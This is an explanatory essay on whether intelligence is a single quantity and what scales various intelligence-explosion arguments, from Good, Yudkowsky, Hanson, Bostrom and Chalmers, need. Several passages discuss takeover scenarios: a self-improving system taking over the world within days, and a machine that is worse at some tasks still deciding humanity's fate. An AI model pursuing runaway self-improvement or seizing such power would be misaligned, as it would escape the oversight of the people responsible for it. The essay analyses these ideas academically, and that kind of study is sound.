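# Is Intelligence a Single Quantity, and Does an Intelligence Explosion Need It to Be?

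## The claim that intelligence could explode, and what measuring it would require

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise in what machines can do, in which each artificial intelligence (AI) system helps to build a better successor. The feedback loop in which AI systems do some or all of the work of improving AI systems is called recursive self-improvement. The idea of an intelligence explosion dates from the 1960s. It matters in debates about the risks of AI because if a machine improved much faster than people could react, they might have no time to notice and correct a mistake.

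Some critics object that intelligence is not the kind of thing that can explode. "Double", "exponential" and "explode" are words for quantities, such as money or bacteria. Intelligence, they say, is a loose collection of abilities, which cannot double any more than a personality can. Even if they are right about intelligence, the argument for an intelligence explosion may survive. That depends on what the argument claims and what sort of measurement each version of it needs.

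### Good's argument

The British statistician Irving John Good, who worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, put the argument into a single paragraph. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The rest takes a few steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine beats every person at every intellectual activity.
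2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine can design better machines than people can. Since people designed it, that should include machines better than itself.
4. Those machines are better designers again, the process repeats, and human intelligence falls far behind.

Good was less explicit than the list. In particular, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of the feedback loop, points out that the repetition is only implicit in his paragraph. Repetition alone is also not enough for an explosion. Suppose each machine improves on the last, but by half as much as the time before, so that they score 100, 150, 175, 187.5 and so on, on some scale of ability. Every machine designs a better one, but none ever reaches 200. Good therefore needed a claim about how big the improvements are, but he wrote only that the explosion would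 "unquestionably" follow.

The paper comes closest to such a claim in a remark about cost. B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intellect would be uneconomical. But if engineers could build one, he thought it fairly probable that a machine costing twice as much would be ultraintelligent. He therefore took the gap between an ordinary mind and one beyond any genius to be small, at least in money.

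### What FOOM adds

The word FOOM, which seems to imitate the sound of something suddenly expanding, comes from a debate on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008 between Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI and its dangers. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts as a book.

In the post "AI Go Foom", Hanson summarised the opposing case as he understood it. A machine can rewrite its own code and redesign its own hardware, which a brain mostly cannot do. Its "intelligence" (his quotation marks) therefore grows faster the smarter it gets, and a system with a faster growth rate eventually wins however far behind it starts. On this view, a single computer might go from less than human intelligence to taking over the world in a few days. Yudkowsky replied that there should be a threshold, so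 that an AI that uses its ideas to improve itself follows a curve that is either flat or FOOM. He illustrated this with a labourer with a wheelbarrow, whose distance covered grows linearly at constant speed but exponentially if speed is proportional to the distance already covered.

FOOM adds to Good's argument the claims that the explosion would be fast and that one local system would pull ahead of everybody else. Good's 1965 paper does not say how fast the explosion would run, though Good (1962) had imagined problems in medicine making "giant strides every month". Yudkowsky measured time in sequential computer operations. A two-gigahertz processor performs about 10<sup>15</sup> of them in a week and about 10<sup>19</sup> in a century. On that scale the range between the two is narrow, and there is no special reason to expect a process that runs at the pace of chips to fall inside it. He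 added that the argument would still hold if FOOM took two years.

Hanson mostly doubted that an intelligence explosion would be local. He gave the counterexample of Douglas Engelbart, whose team in the 1960s built computer tools partly to help it build better tools, and in 1968 gave the first public demonstration of the mouse. The team lost most of its funding a few years later and never overtook other groups. Hanson thought this was because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community. Yudkowsky thought the feedback loop had been too weak because Engelbart's tools did not change their users' brains, whereas an AI could change the system doing the improving.

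In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) restated the disagreement using the analogy of a nuclear reactor. In a pile of uranium, *k* is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. In the first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942, *k* was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the physicists shut the pile down. Yudkowsky sorted opinions about self-improving AI in the same way. In a "fizzle", each round of improvement yields less than the one before. In a "combustion", AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy. In an "explosion", which Yudkowsky equated with "AI-go-FOOM", the returns are so large and quick that one system gets far ahead of the others.

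He disclaimed any argument by analogy, and rightly, because the comparison fails on measurement. Physicists can count neutrons, but there is no agreed way to count intelligence. Later descriptions of FOOM are worded as if there were. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* uses the term to mean an AI becoming "orders of magnitude more intelligent" within days or hours, and an order of magnitude is a factor of ten. *Foom & Doom 1* allows days, weeks or perhaps months and gives no multiple. In its scenario, a small team's system goes from "unimpressive" to superintelligent.

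### Order, gaps and a true zero

Calling one mind "ten times smarter" than another assumes three things. First, the minds being compared can be ranked in a single order, so that of any two, either one is smarter or they are equal. Second, the gaps between them have sizes, so that one gap can be compared with another. Third, there is a zero point, meaning no intelligence at all, from which to count the multiples. A ranking does not establish the sizes of the gaps, and even knowing those sizes does not establish that there is a zero.

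In the 1940s, the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens named the scales that correspond to these claims. An ordinal scale fixes only the order. On a scale of mineral hardness, for example, a mineral gets a higher number than any it scratches, but the numbers do not measure how much harder it is. An interval scale also fixes the sizes of the gaps, and a ratio scale adds a true zero.

Temperature shows that a scale can measure differences consistently without having a true zero. The step from 10°C to 20°C equals the step from 20°C to 30°C, and in Fahrenheit both steps are 18 degrees. But a day at 20°C is not twice as hot as a day at 10°C, because zero on the Celsius scale is only the freezing point of water. In Fahrenheit the same two days are at 68° and 50°, a ratio of 1.36. Ratios are meaningful on the kelvin scale because it starts at absolute zero, the lowest possible temperature. On that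 scale the two days are at about 293 and 283, so the warmer one is about 3.5% hotter. People had used thermometers for well over a century before anyone proposed such a scale, so the lack of a zero for intelligence today does not prove that none exists.

Chess has an interval scale for a mental skill. Yudkowsky notes that in the Elo rating system, a given gap in points corresponds, in theory, to the same chance of winning anywhere on the scale. But a player rated 2000 can't be called twice as good as one rated 1000, because adding 500 points to every player's rating would change the ratio between their ratings without changing any prediction.

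Stevens was cautious about tests of the mind. His classification, which *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces, lists raw test scores as ordinal, like the hardness of minerals. It lists standard scores, which give a person's distance from the average, as interval, but with a question mark. Statisticians have disputed the whole scheme. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, objected to using it to guide the design of statistical software. The temperature example depends only on whether a statement stays true when different numbers record the same facts, so it holds however that dispute is settled.

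### What exponential growth needs

Growth is linear when a quantity gains the same amount in each period. It is exponential when the quantity gains the same percentage in each period, so that it doubles at regular intervals. It is faster than exponential when that percentage rises without limit.

| | Start | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (add 2) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
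| Exponential (double) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Faster than exponential (square) | 2 | 4 | 16 | 256 | 65,536 | 4,294,967,296 |

The rows agree for the first period, so two measurements are not enough to distinguish them. Even the squaring row is finite at every date, whereas singular growth would pass every finite level before some fixed date.

Suppose that these numbers are scores on an ordinal scale of intelligence, so that only their order carries information. We can then replace them with any other numbers in the same order. For example, we can replace each number with its base-2 logarithm, which is the power to which 2 must be raised to give that number. The machines stay the same, but the doubling row becomes 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, which is linear, and the squaring row becomes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, which is only exponential.

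The same trick can produce any rising curve. If the best machine's score *s*(*t*) rises steadily with time *t*, and *g*(*t*) is any other rising curve, we can replace each score *s*(*t*) with *g*(*t*) without changing how any machines rank. On an ordinal scale, "intelligence is growing exponentially" and "intelligence is growing ever more slowly" are therefore equally good descriptions of the same history.

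An interval scale rules out most of this stretching. Temperatures of 10, 20, 40 and 80°C double each time, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 50, 68, 104 and 176, which don't. The claim that intelligence doubles therefore needs a scale with a true zero. On both temperature scales, though, each gap is twice the one before it, so an interval scale can support the claim that improvements in intelligence keep doubling, which is a good part of what people mean by "exponential".

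The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) set a weaker requirement in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They point out that a graph of exponentially growing intelligence needs a vertical axis that ranks minds in a single order. But a ranking is not enough, because any formula that includes a rate of change of intelligence, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's growth equation, also needs differences in intelligence to have definite sizes.

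People who wanted numbers have mostly measured something other than intelligence. Good used money, citing an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world. He suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes", though he was not sure whether the value would be positive or negative. In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson preferred total capacity to do things, something like economic output. He reasoned that because the world has about ten orders of magnitude of people, a system able to take it over must be roughly that much bigger than one person. Yudkowsky defined intelligence as efficiency at hitting small targets in a large space of possibilities across many domains. But he admitted that this definition does not correspond very directly to most of what history records, and he suggested reasoning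 about quantities that people can observe.

Recent models of self-improvement often track how efficiently AI systems use computing power. This avoids what *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the "extremely thorny issues" of measuring intelligence, but the paper acknowledges that the result is a model of an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, rather than an intelligence explosion. Money, output and efficiency all have true zeros, so it makes sense to say that they double. A further argument is still needed to show that enough of any of them would amount to what Good had in mind.

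### One number or a list

Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves object to ranking intelligence in a single order. A capability profile lists separate abilities, each with its own level, while a scalar is one number. Reducing the profile to a scalar requires deciding how much each ability counts, and that decision can determine the ranking.

Suppose three systems are scored in mathematics, writing and planning. System A scores 9, 3 and 5, system B scores 5, 7 and 6, and system C scores 9, 8 and 6. C dominates A and B, meaning that it is at least as good as each of them at every ability and better at one or more. C therefore has the highest weighted total whatever the weights, as long as they are all positive. The ranking of A and B depends on the weights. B wins by 18 to 17 if the weights are equal, and A wins by 26 to 23 if mathematics counts double. Adding the scores also assumes that a point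 in mathematics is worth a point in writing, so gaps must be comparable across abilities, whereas dominance requires only an order within each ability.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that real minds are mostly like A and B. The best chess program cannot find its way to city hall, and a self-driving car cannot submit a legal chess move. If some formula gave a system an intelligence of 3.56, they argue, another formula about as plausible would give a very different figure. How much this matters depends on how strongly abilities are correlated. If a system that is better at one thing is nearly always better at the rest, most reasonable ways of weighting abilities will rank most pairs of systems the same way. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow for this, saying that a single scale loses a huge amount of information to the extent that the correlations are weak. The strength of their objection therefore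 depends partly on measuring these correlations in people and in AI systems. The objection does not affect Good's definition, because a machine that far surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity ranks above them however the abilities are weighted.

The phrase "ten Von Neumanns smarter than one" is hard to interpret. John von Neumann (1903–1957) was a Hungarian-American mathematician who founded game theory with the economist Oskar Morgenstern, and people still use him as an example of extreme intelligence. Yudkowsky did so when describing the fizzle, where millions of von Neumanns get only logarithmically more done than one. The "ten" in the phrase is a count of people, and reading it as an amount of intelligence requires a scale.

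## Arguments over whether the explosion needs a single quantity

### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom's growth equation, from his book *Superintelligence* (2014), is short:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. While people supply all the effort, the equation only describes progress as effort divided by difficulty. Once the system works on itself, any gain in intelligence increases the effort, which raises its intelligence further.

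The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives the timetable of Bostrom's model. Intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold just before month 18, and approaches infinity at month 18. A few assumptions reproduce these figures. The system starts with an intelligence of 1 and contributes effort equal to its intelligence, while the outside world contributes a constant effort of 1. Recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that a system twice as intelligent is half as hard to improve by one unit. If *I* is intelligence and *k* is a constant, then

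d*I*/d*t* = *k* × *I* × (1 + *I*)

where *k* is such that the outside effort alone would double intelligence every 18 months. With the system helping, the first doubling takes 7.5 months, the second 4.7 and the third 2.7.

Stretching the scale, as one can with any ordinal scale, removes this acceleration. Suppose we replace every score *I* with *I*/(1 + *I*):

| Month | 0 | 6 | 12 | 15 | 17 | 18 |
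|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *I* | 1.0 | 1.7 | 3.8 | 8.2 | 25 | infinite |
| *I*/(1 + *I*) | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

On the new scale, intelligence grows by about 4% a month and doubles once in a year and a half. Most people wouldn't call that an explosion, yet both rows describe the same machines on the same dates. To choose between the rows, we would have to know what a machine at 25 (or 0.96) can do, and the equation doesn't include that information.

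### Davis's objection and MIRI's reply

In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a review of Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to treating intelligence as a potentially infinite quantity with a single well-defined value. He expected Bostrom to answer that this was a simplification to make the analysis concrete, but he thought the argument "depends rather strongly on this idealization". Without it, he thought, important parts of the argument become much weaker, such as the expectation that machines will go quickly from human to superhuman intelligence.

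Davis accepted that some quantities related to intelligence, such as processing speed, memory and brain size, are single numbers, but he objected that nobody knows how they relate to it. They do not seem to explain much of the difference in intelligence between people, and animal intelligence does not even have a useful definition to compare them with. He also doubted that more intelligence must bring correspondingly more power. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to compare to a person as a person does to a mouse, and Davis asked what would follow if the comparison were more like an elephant to a mouse.

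The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley organisation that published the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate as a book, replied to him in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. The reply points out that Bostrom offered his equations "for illustration only" and called the single dimension a simplifying assumption. Bostrom also wrote that one could instead represent a mind's abilities as a surface in a many-dimensional space, which is a capability profile in geometrical terms. He remarked that knowing an AI had an IQ of 6,455 would tell us nothing about what it could do.

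In place of the equation, MIRI lists five questions, none of which refers to a total amount of intelligence. Will the first superintelligent AI come from systems that improve themselves? How much of the improvement will come from an ability, such as programming, that helps to improve itself? Will gains in that ability set off further gains, or will they keep stalling? Will those gains carry over to other abilities people care about? How fast will all this happen?

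MIRI also defends using vague quantities. It imagines a Sumerian merchant 5,000 years ago who notices that writing lets good ideas accumulate and lead to better ones. He predicts that if writing catches on, "society's knowledge level" will rise at an accelerating rate. That level can't be measured as a number, and he could not have predicted anything precise. He would still have been closer to the truth than someone who expected knowledge to stay the same.

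The reply works for the claim that an explosion could happen, but it is weaker on speed, Davis's main target. The merchant had no way of knowing whether the rise would take fifty years or five thousand. A forecast of speed can do without a scale of intelligence. "Eighteen months from the first self-improving AI to one that beats every human scientist" needs only two dates and a way to recognise each event. But calculating the eighteen months in advance requires a law of growth for something measurable, and nobody can measure the quantity in Bostrom's equation. MIRI's own case for a rapid explosion relies largely on a measurable difference, the much greater speed of computer hardware compared with neurons.

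### Chalmers's version without intelligence

Four years before Bostrom's book, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, had already restated the argument so that it does not mention intelligence. (He uses "singularity" for an intelligence explosion, whether or not anything becomes infinite.) He first gives a version that assumes a measure of intelligence, and he concedes a weakness in it. If the argument succeeds on one measure, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure on which it fails, so it is interesting only for measures that match our intuitions fairly well. Then he replaces intelligence with two abilities, *G* and *H*, and two premises:

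1. *G* amplifies itself. People can create a system with more *G* than they have. From then on, any increase in *G* brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with *G*.
2. *H*, some other ability that we care about, goes along with *G*, in the sense that enough *G* always brings any given level of *H*.

The conclusion is that *G* will rise far above human levels, and *H* will rise with it, unless there are "defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops a system from using its ability to create other systems, such as a war, an energy shortage or a decision not to go ahead.

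Chalmers's example of *G* is programming ability, and his example of *H* is some specific reasoning ability. Suppose people score 1 at programming and the best programmer they can build scores 1.2. The new system is 20% better than people, so by the first premise it can build something at least 20% better than the best that people can build, a score of at least 1.44. The next generation reaches at least 1.73, and the 26th passes 100. The first premise needs to hold only for enough generations to reach an important level of ability.

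The second premise is much weaker than the first. The first requires what Chalmers calls strict tracking, in which the ability to create *G* rises at least in proportion to *G*, so a system with twice the *G* of another must have at least twice the ability to create it. The second premise requires only loose tracking. It would still be true if reasoning ability rose by a single step each time programming ability rose tenfold, as long as the steps kept coming, though the explosion in reasoning would then be slow.

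In the original argument, intelligence both improved itself and made the result matter. Chalmers instead has one ability, *G*, improve itself, and relies on its correlation with another, *H*, to make the result matter. His argument still needs a single number for *G*, in this case programming ability, because ratios of *G* are meaningful only if *G* has a ratio scale. For *H* it needs only an order. This is progress, since some aspects of programming, such as how long a finished program takes to run, already have units. But MIRI notes that programming may itself consist of several abilities, such as searching for code that meets a requirement and testing the code efficiently. If so, the objection to a single number for intelligence also applies to programming.

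The first premise would be false if there were a ceiling just above human ability, if people could not build anything better than themselves at the relevant task, or if each gain led to a smaller one. Chalmers considered the last possibility perhaps the most serious. The second premise would be false if other abilities did not improve along with the first, so that machines became much better at programming but no better at science, war or making peace. Chalmers called the amount of correlation to expect between abilities "a substantive open question", and added that correlations found in people need not hold in artificial systems.

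Chalmers then relaxed the premises. The correlation need only hold for one type of machine, and *G* can correlate with the ability to create systems that have *H* rather than with *H* itself. In his example, there is little reason to think that a better designer of machines would be happier, but it might be better at designing happy machines. This bears on the objection that abilities are unrelated, because a superb programmer that knows no chemistry might still be able to write a program that learns chemistry.

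Chalmers also allowed *G* and *H* to amplify each other, so that neither has to improve itself alone. Hanson had described such a loop in 2008, in one of the posts that he and Yudkowsky later collected. Tools of type A help to improve tools of type B, B helps C, C helps D, and D helps A. His imaginary company, UberTool, plans to put a set of such tools through a "storm" of mutual improvement in private until it can take over most industries. The loop involves several tools rather than a single quantity, and whether it takes off depends on how strongly each tool helps the next. Suppose that a 10% improvement in A leads to 10% improvements in B, C and D, but the 10% improvement in D improves A by only 2%. The next round then starts from 2%, and the storm dies out even though the other links are strong. Hanson thought this was the usual outcome, and he counted no more than three storms in human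 history that had been big enough to change the growth rate of the world economy substantially.

Thorstad mainly criticizes Chalmers's evidence for the first premise. Chalmers had argued that even small differences in design ability have large effects. His example was Turing, who helped give the world the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that the example confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still much worse at designing computers. If the premise is instead about design ability, the example still does not fit, because it is not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything.

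Thorstad rejects the growth assumptions behind the explosion and does not think it will happen. He is willing to grant that general intelligence is a coherent idea, and he notes that Chalmers may not need it. Chalmers also regarded the growth assumptions as the weak point. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 commentaries on his paper, he wrote that the success of his argument may depend largely on how a system's ability relates to the ability of the systems it can design. He was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on this.

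### Intelligence and "betterness"

Hanson has a more basic objection. On his view, "intelligent" is mostly a word for doing well at many unrelated mental tasks, and people get better at those tasks one at a time. He parodied the explosion argument by imagining that somebody discovers the beginnings of a general theory of betterness. This person uses the theory to become better at everything, including theories of betterness. The improved theory makes the person better still, and after a few rounds of this "betterness explosion" the person can take over the world. Nobody worries about this, because we do not expect anyone to find such a theory. Hanson thought a comprehensive theory of intelligence would be similar. It could exist, but he did not expect it to add much power.

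Some of Hanson's readers replied that the comparison was unfair. No single mechanism makes cups of tea, cars and planets better, but all of a person's mental abilities come from one brain, so there could well be mechanisms that support many of them at once. Improving such a mechanism would improve all the abilities it supports. This does not prove that such mechanisms exist, but it means Hanson's objection depends on how minds work, not just on the meaning of a word.

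The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) that "intelligence" is a useful concept in the same way as "strength". Saying that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother summarizes many facts about lifting, gripping and wrestling that nearly always go together. There may be no answer to whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger, because one might win at boxing and the other at lifting weights, but the concept still works for big differences. Arm strength goes with leg strength because hormones, age and training affect all the muscles. Alexander sees similar common causes for mental abilities, such as health and schooling in people and the number of neurons across species.

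For AI, the common causes Alexander names are computing power, training data and the arrangement of the network. For years, researchers tried to build in special knowledge for each task, such as linguistics for translation, but large general networks that learned from a lot of data outperformed those systems. Alexander calls this pattern the "bitter lesson", a term from the computer scientist Richard Sutton. GPT-4 was better than GPT-2 at both mathematical and verbal tests, although nobody had developed the two skills separately. This is good evidence against the view that a machine's abilities have nothing in common. It does not address the other half of Hanson's claim, about how much power a better understanding of the common mechanism would add.

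Alexander then describes a "strength explosion". Somebody puts steroids in a box with a very tight lid, and anyone strong enough to open it can take them and become stronger. This needs no exact definition of strength, and he thinks an intelligence explosion needs no exact definition of intelligence either. He says the example shows only that the idea is coherent, not that an explosion will happen. The box also gives only one boost. An explosion would need a long row of boxes, each with a tighter lid and stronger steroids than the last. Whether each dose would make someone strong enough to open the next box is again a question about growth.

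Another parody separates the two issues better, by showing that a self-improvement argument can fail even when nobody disputes the quantity. Chalmers heard it from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. It defines a superteacher as one who surpasses every existing teacher at teaching. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Teaching ability is coherent, and everyone knows that some teachers are better than others, but the argument still looks wrong. We may not be able to train a superteacher, a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the pupils' brains set a limit.

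### Better at everything

Bostrom's book can also be criticized for using "intelligence" in several senses. When he defines superintelligence, he means many abilities, with performance far above the human level in virtually all domains of interest. In the growth equation, he means a single number. When he discusses what goals a machine might have, he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. The first sense explains why a superintelligence would be good at designing AI, which is one of those abilities, and the second explains why its intelligence would grow exponentially. But if intelligence is only a collection of abilities, there may be no variable to put into the equation. If it is only a single quantity, a machine could score high on it and still have no talent for designing AI.

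Defenders can reply that a machine better than people at every cognitive task would also be better at improving any given ability, at improving its ability to improve that ability, and so on. This argument from dominance is Good's, and it doesn't require weighting different abilities to combine them into a single score.

A critic can object that being good at something is different from being good at improving it. Someone who designs a stronger chess program may be a poor chess player, so there is no reason to expect each ability to grow in proportion to its own level. This objection is correct and counts against exponential growth, but it doesn't refute the dominance argument, because a machine that is better at every task is also better at designing chess programs.

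The dominance argument also leaves open whether the machine's successor will dominate it in turn, because it establishes only that the machine is a better designer than people. The best available design might be much better at mathematics and slightly worse at writing. Whether each machine in Good's chain was an improvement on the last would then depend on how much the lost ability mattered.

Dominance is also a lot to ask for at the start. In the following example, higher numbers mean better performance, and the numbers are meaningful only within each column:

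| | Programming | Biology | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Coder | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Polymath | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Supercoder | 14 | 4 | 3 |

Coder is better than people at programming but worse at everything else, so the two cannot be ranked without weighting the different abilities. Polymath ranks above both whatever the weights. Good's argument does not apply until something like Polymath exists, but Chalmers's can start with Coder because it needs only the advantage in programming. Chalmers noted that in principle the process could even begin with a system whose overall intelligence was far below the human level, provided that it could improve itself.

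The outcome depends on what Coder can build. If it can build Polymath, then a machine that cannot be ranked has produced one that is better than people at everything, and the lack of a single scale made no difference. If every improvement leads only to Supercoder and its descendants, the explosion happens only in programming, and Supercoder cannot be ranked against people or even against Polymath. Chalmers's second premise is that the process sooner or later goes towards Polymath.

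### Better at only some things

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect machines more like Coder. They adopt the philosopher Susan Schneider's term "savant system" for a machine that is superhuman at some tasks and clearly below people at others, and they think such systems are much more likely than a superintelligence that beats us at virtually everything. They call human minds "familiar intelligence" and AI "strange intelligence", because AI's strengths and weaknesses come in combinations that we are not used to. People evolved to find food and partners in a physical world, while AI has a different architecture, different goals and a different history. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages as long as these differences remain.

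Chilson and Schwitzgebel give the example of image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture. Researchers can make a classifier get a picture wrong by altering it too slightly for a person to notice. Some critics concluded that such programs understand nothing, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite later experiments which found that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people cannot see. Optical illusions fool people in a similar way, and nobody takes them as proof that humans lack intelligence. A single ridiculous mistake might show that a machine was far below us if intelligence were one number, but if intelligence is a profile of abilities, the mistake shows only that the machine is weak in one of them.

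Their argument therefore counts against inferring broad ability from a high IQ score, and also against inferring from a silly mistake that a machine is harmless. Schneider adds that people who wait for AI to become humanlike before they expect superintelligence could be caught off guard. Their case against a single scale also does not show that machines must remain bad at AI research, which could even be a strange intelligence's greatest strength.

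In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, an online supplement to their book about the dangers of superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares agree that it is not, and cite Davis's review as an example of the criticism. They also accept that more hardware may not always produce a smarter AI, that greater intelligence may not always bring more power, and that there may be bottlenecks and plateaus. But they argue that animal intelligence is not a single scalar either, and humans still went to the moon while chimpanzees did not. They see no reason to expect the obstacles to lie close to the human level.

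The comparison between humans and chimpanzees is useful because it doesn't assume that the more powerful side is better at everything. *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, a post in the newsletter *AGI Friday*, first defines human-level AI as the point at which we can no longer find any way in which AI is less capable than people. It then concedes that adult humans may not beat chimpanzees at everything. Even so, chimpanzees survive because people let them. A machine could likewise be worse than us at some tasks and still decide what happens to us. But this is only one case, and much of the human advantage comes from knowledge that many people built up over many generations. The comparison shows that uneven abilities can go with overwhelming power, but not which combinations of abilities do.

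The same post borrows a joke from *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), an April Fools' Day paper that gives seven mock proofs that no machine could ever be larger than a human. One argues that "human-level largeness" is meaningless because it could refer to height, volume, weight, or the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height. It adds that any future machine will surely be larger than people on some measures and smaller on others. This reasoning must be wrong, since lorries are larger than people, and it closely resembles the reasoning about intelligence.

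Even if there is no single measure, one thing can be ahead of another on all the measures that matter. A lorry, for example, is taller, wider and heavier than a person. This analogy is enough to refute the claim that superhuman AI is impossible by definition. But a lamp post, which Garfinkel and colleagues mention in a footnote, is taller than a person and also narrower. Whether future AI will resemble the lorry or the lamp post is an empirical question that the analogy cannot settle.

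The analogy is also less helpful for talk of multiples, because even "twice as large" has no single meaning. A statue twice as tall as another of the same shape has four times the surface area and eight times the volume. People can agree that it is larger and still disagree by a factor of four about how much larger. Critics of "ten times smarter" therefore have a point that the joke doesn't answer.

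A reader of the newsletter post gave the best answer to the chimpanzee comparison. The reader expected AI systems, however skilled they become, to keep doing some things that look incredibly dumb and are bad for the systems themselves. They would learn to avoid many of their weak spots, as people turn on the light in a dark room, but a system attempting something really big would run into some tasks it was very bad at. The reader still saw a danger, but thought it would look stranger than the usual picture of a machine that solves every problem smoothly. The same applies to self-improvement. If AI research needs ten skills and a machine has nine, people may have to supply the tenth, and self-improvement can then go no faster than they work.

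### What each version has to measure

The versions of the argument differ in which scales they need:

| Version | What needs a scale | Needs one number for intelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| Good: a machine better at everything designs a better one | Each ability, in order only | No |
| Chalmers: one ability improves itself and others follow | Ratios for the self-improving ability, order for the others | No |
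| Hanson's loop of mutually improving tools | The improvement in each tool and the strength of each link | No |
| Bostrom's equation | Intelligence itself, with gaps and, in the 18-month example, ratios | Yes |
| AI becomes "orders of magnitude more intelligent" | Intelligence itself, with ratios | Yes |

The claim Thorstad criticizes belongs in the last row. He defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, and he asks what such a number could mean. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. Thorstad leaves open whether some definition makes this true, but he says that anyone who believes it must provide such a definition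 and a reason to think that intelligence so defined would bring the powers that an explosion is supposed to bring.

Defenders can avoid this demand by dropping the multiple and saying that machines will come to do AI research far better than people, and that enough other abilities will follow for the result to be dangerous. MIRI gives Bostrom's list of these abilities: strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. A machine that was far ahead at these would be no less dangerous for being bad at painting. This claim needs no total score, but it does need the abilities on the list to rise together, or at least to follow from progress in AI research. Proving that intelligence has no single scale would refute the bottom two rows of the table. To refute the others, critics would have to show that the abilities do not rise together in the machines people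 actually build, or that the gains from each round of improvement are too small to sustain an explosion.

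## Formal definitions that reduce intelligence to one number

Bostrom's equation and the phrase "orders of magnitude more intelligent" both require a numerical measure of intelligence. The best-known proposal is *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. They summarized existing definitions from psychologists and AI researchers as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then turned that summary into a formula.

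### Universal intelligence

An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, such as a person, a dog or a program. An environment is anything that responds to those actions, such as a game or a maze. On each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. The reward represents the goal, much as experimenters reward an animal with food because they cannot explain the task to it.

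An agent's success in one environment is the total reward it can expect there. Over endless turns that total could be infinite, so Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. The more common solution is to give later rewards less weight, but then someone has to choose how much less. If each reward counts 5% less than the one before, the agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 turns ahead.

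They include every such environment that a computer program can describe. There are infinitely many, so they cannot all have the same weight, and Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones. The Kolmogorov complexity of something is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low complexity because a short loop can print it. A trillion random digits have a high complexity because the program has to contain more or less the whole string. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. The formula is

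Υ(*π*) = Σ<sub>*μ* in *E*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

where *π* is the agent, *E* is the set of environments, *μ* is one of them, *K*(*μ*) is its complexity, and *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in it. The sum, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The formula 2*k*<sup>4</sup> − 20*k*<sup>3</sup> + 70*k*<sup>2</sup> − 98*k* + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but its fifth value, 58, would count as wrong on an IQ test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to performance in decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

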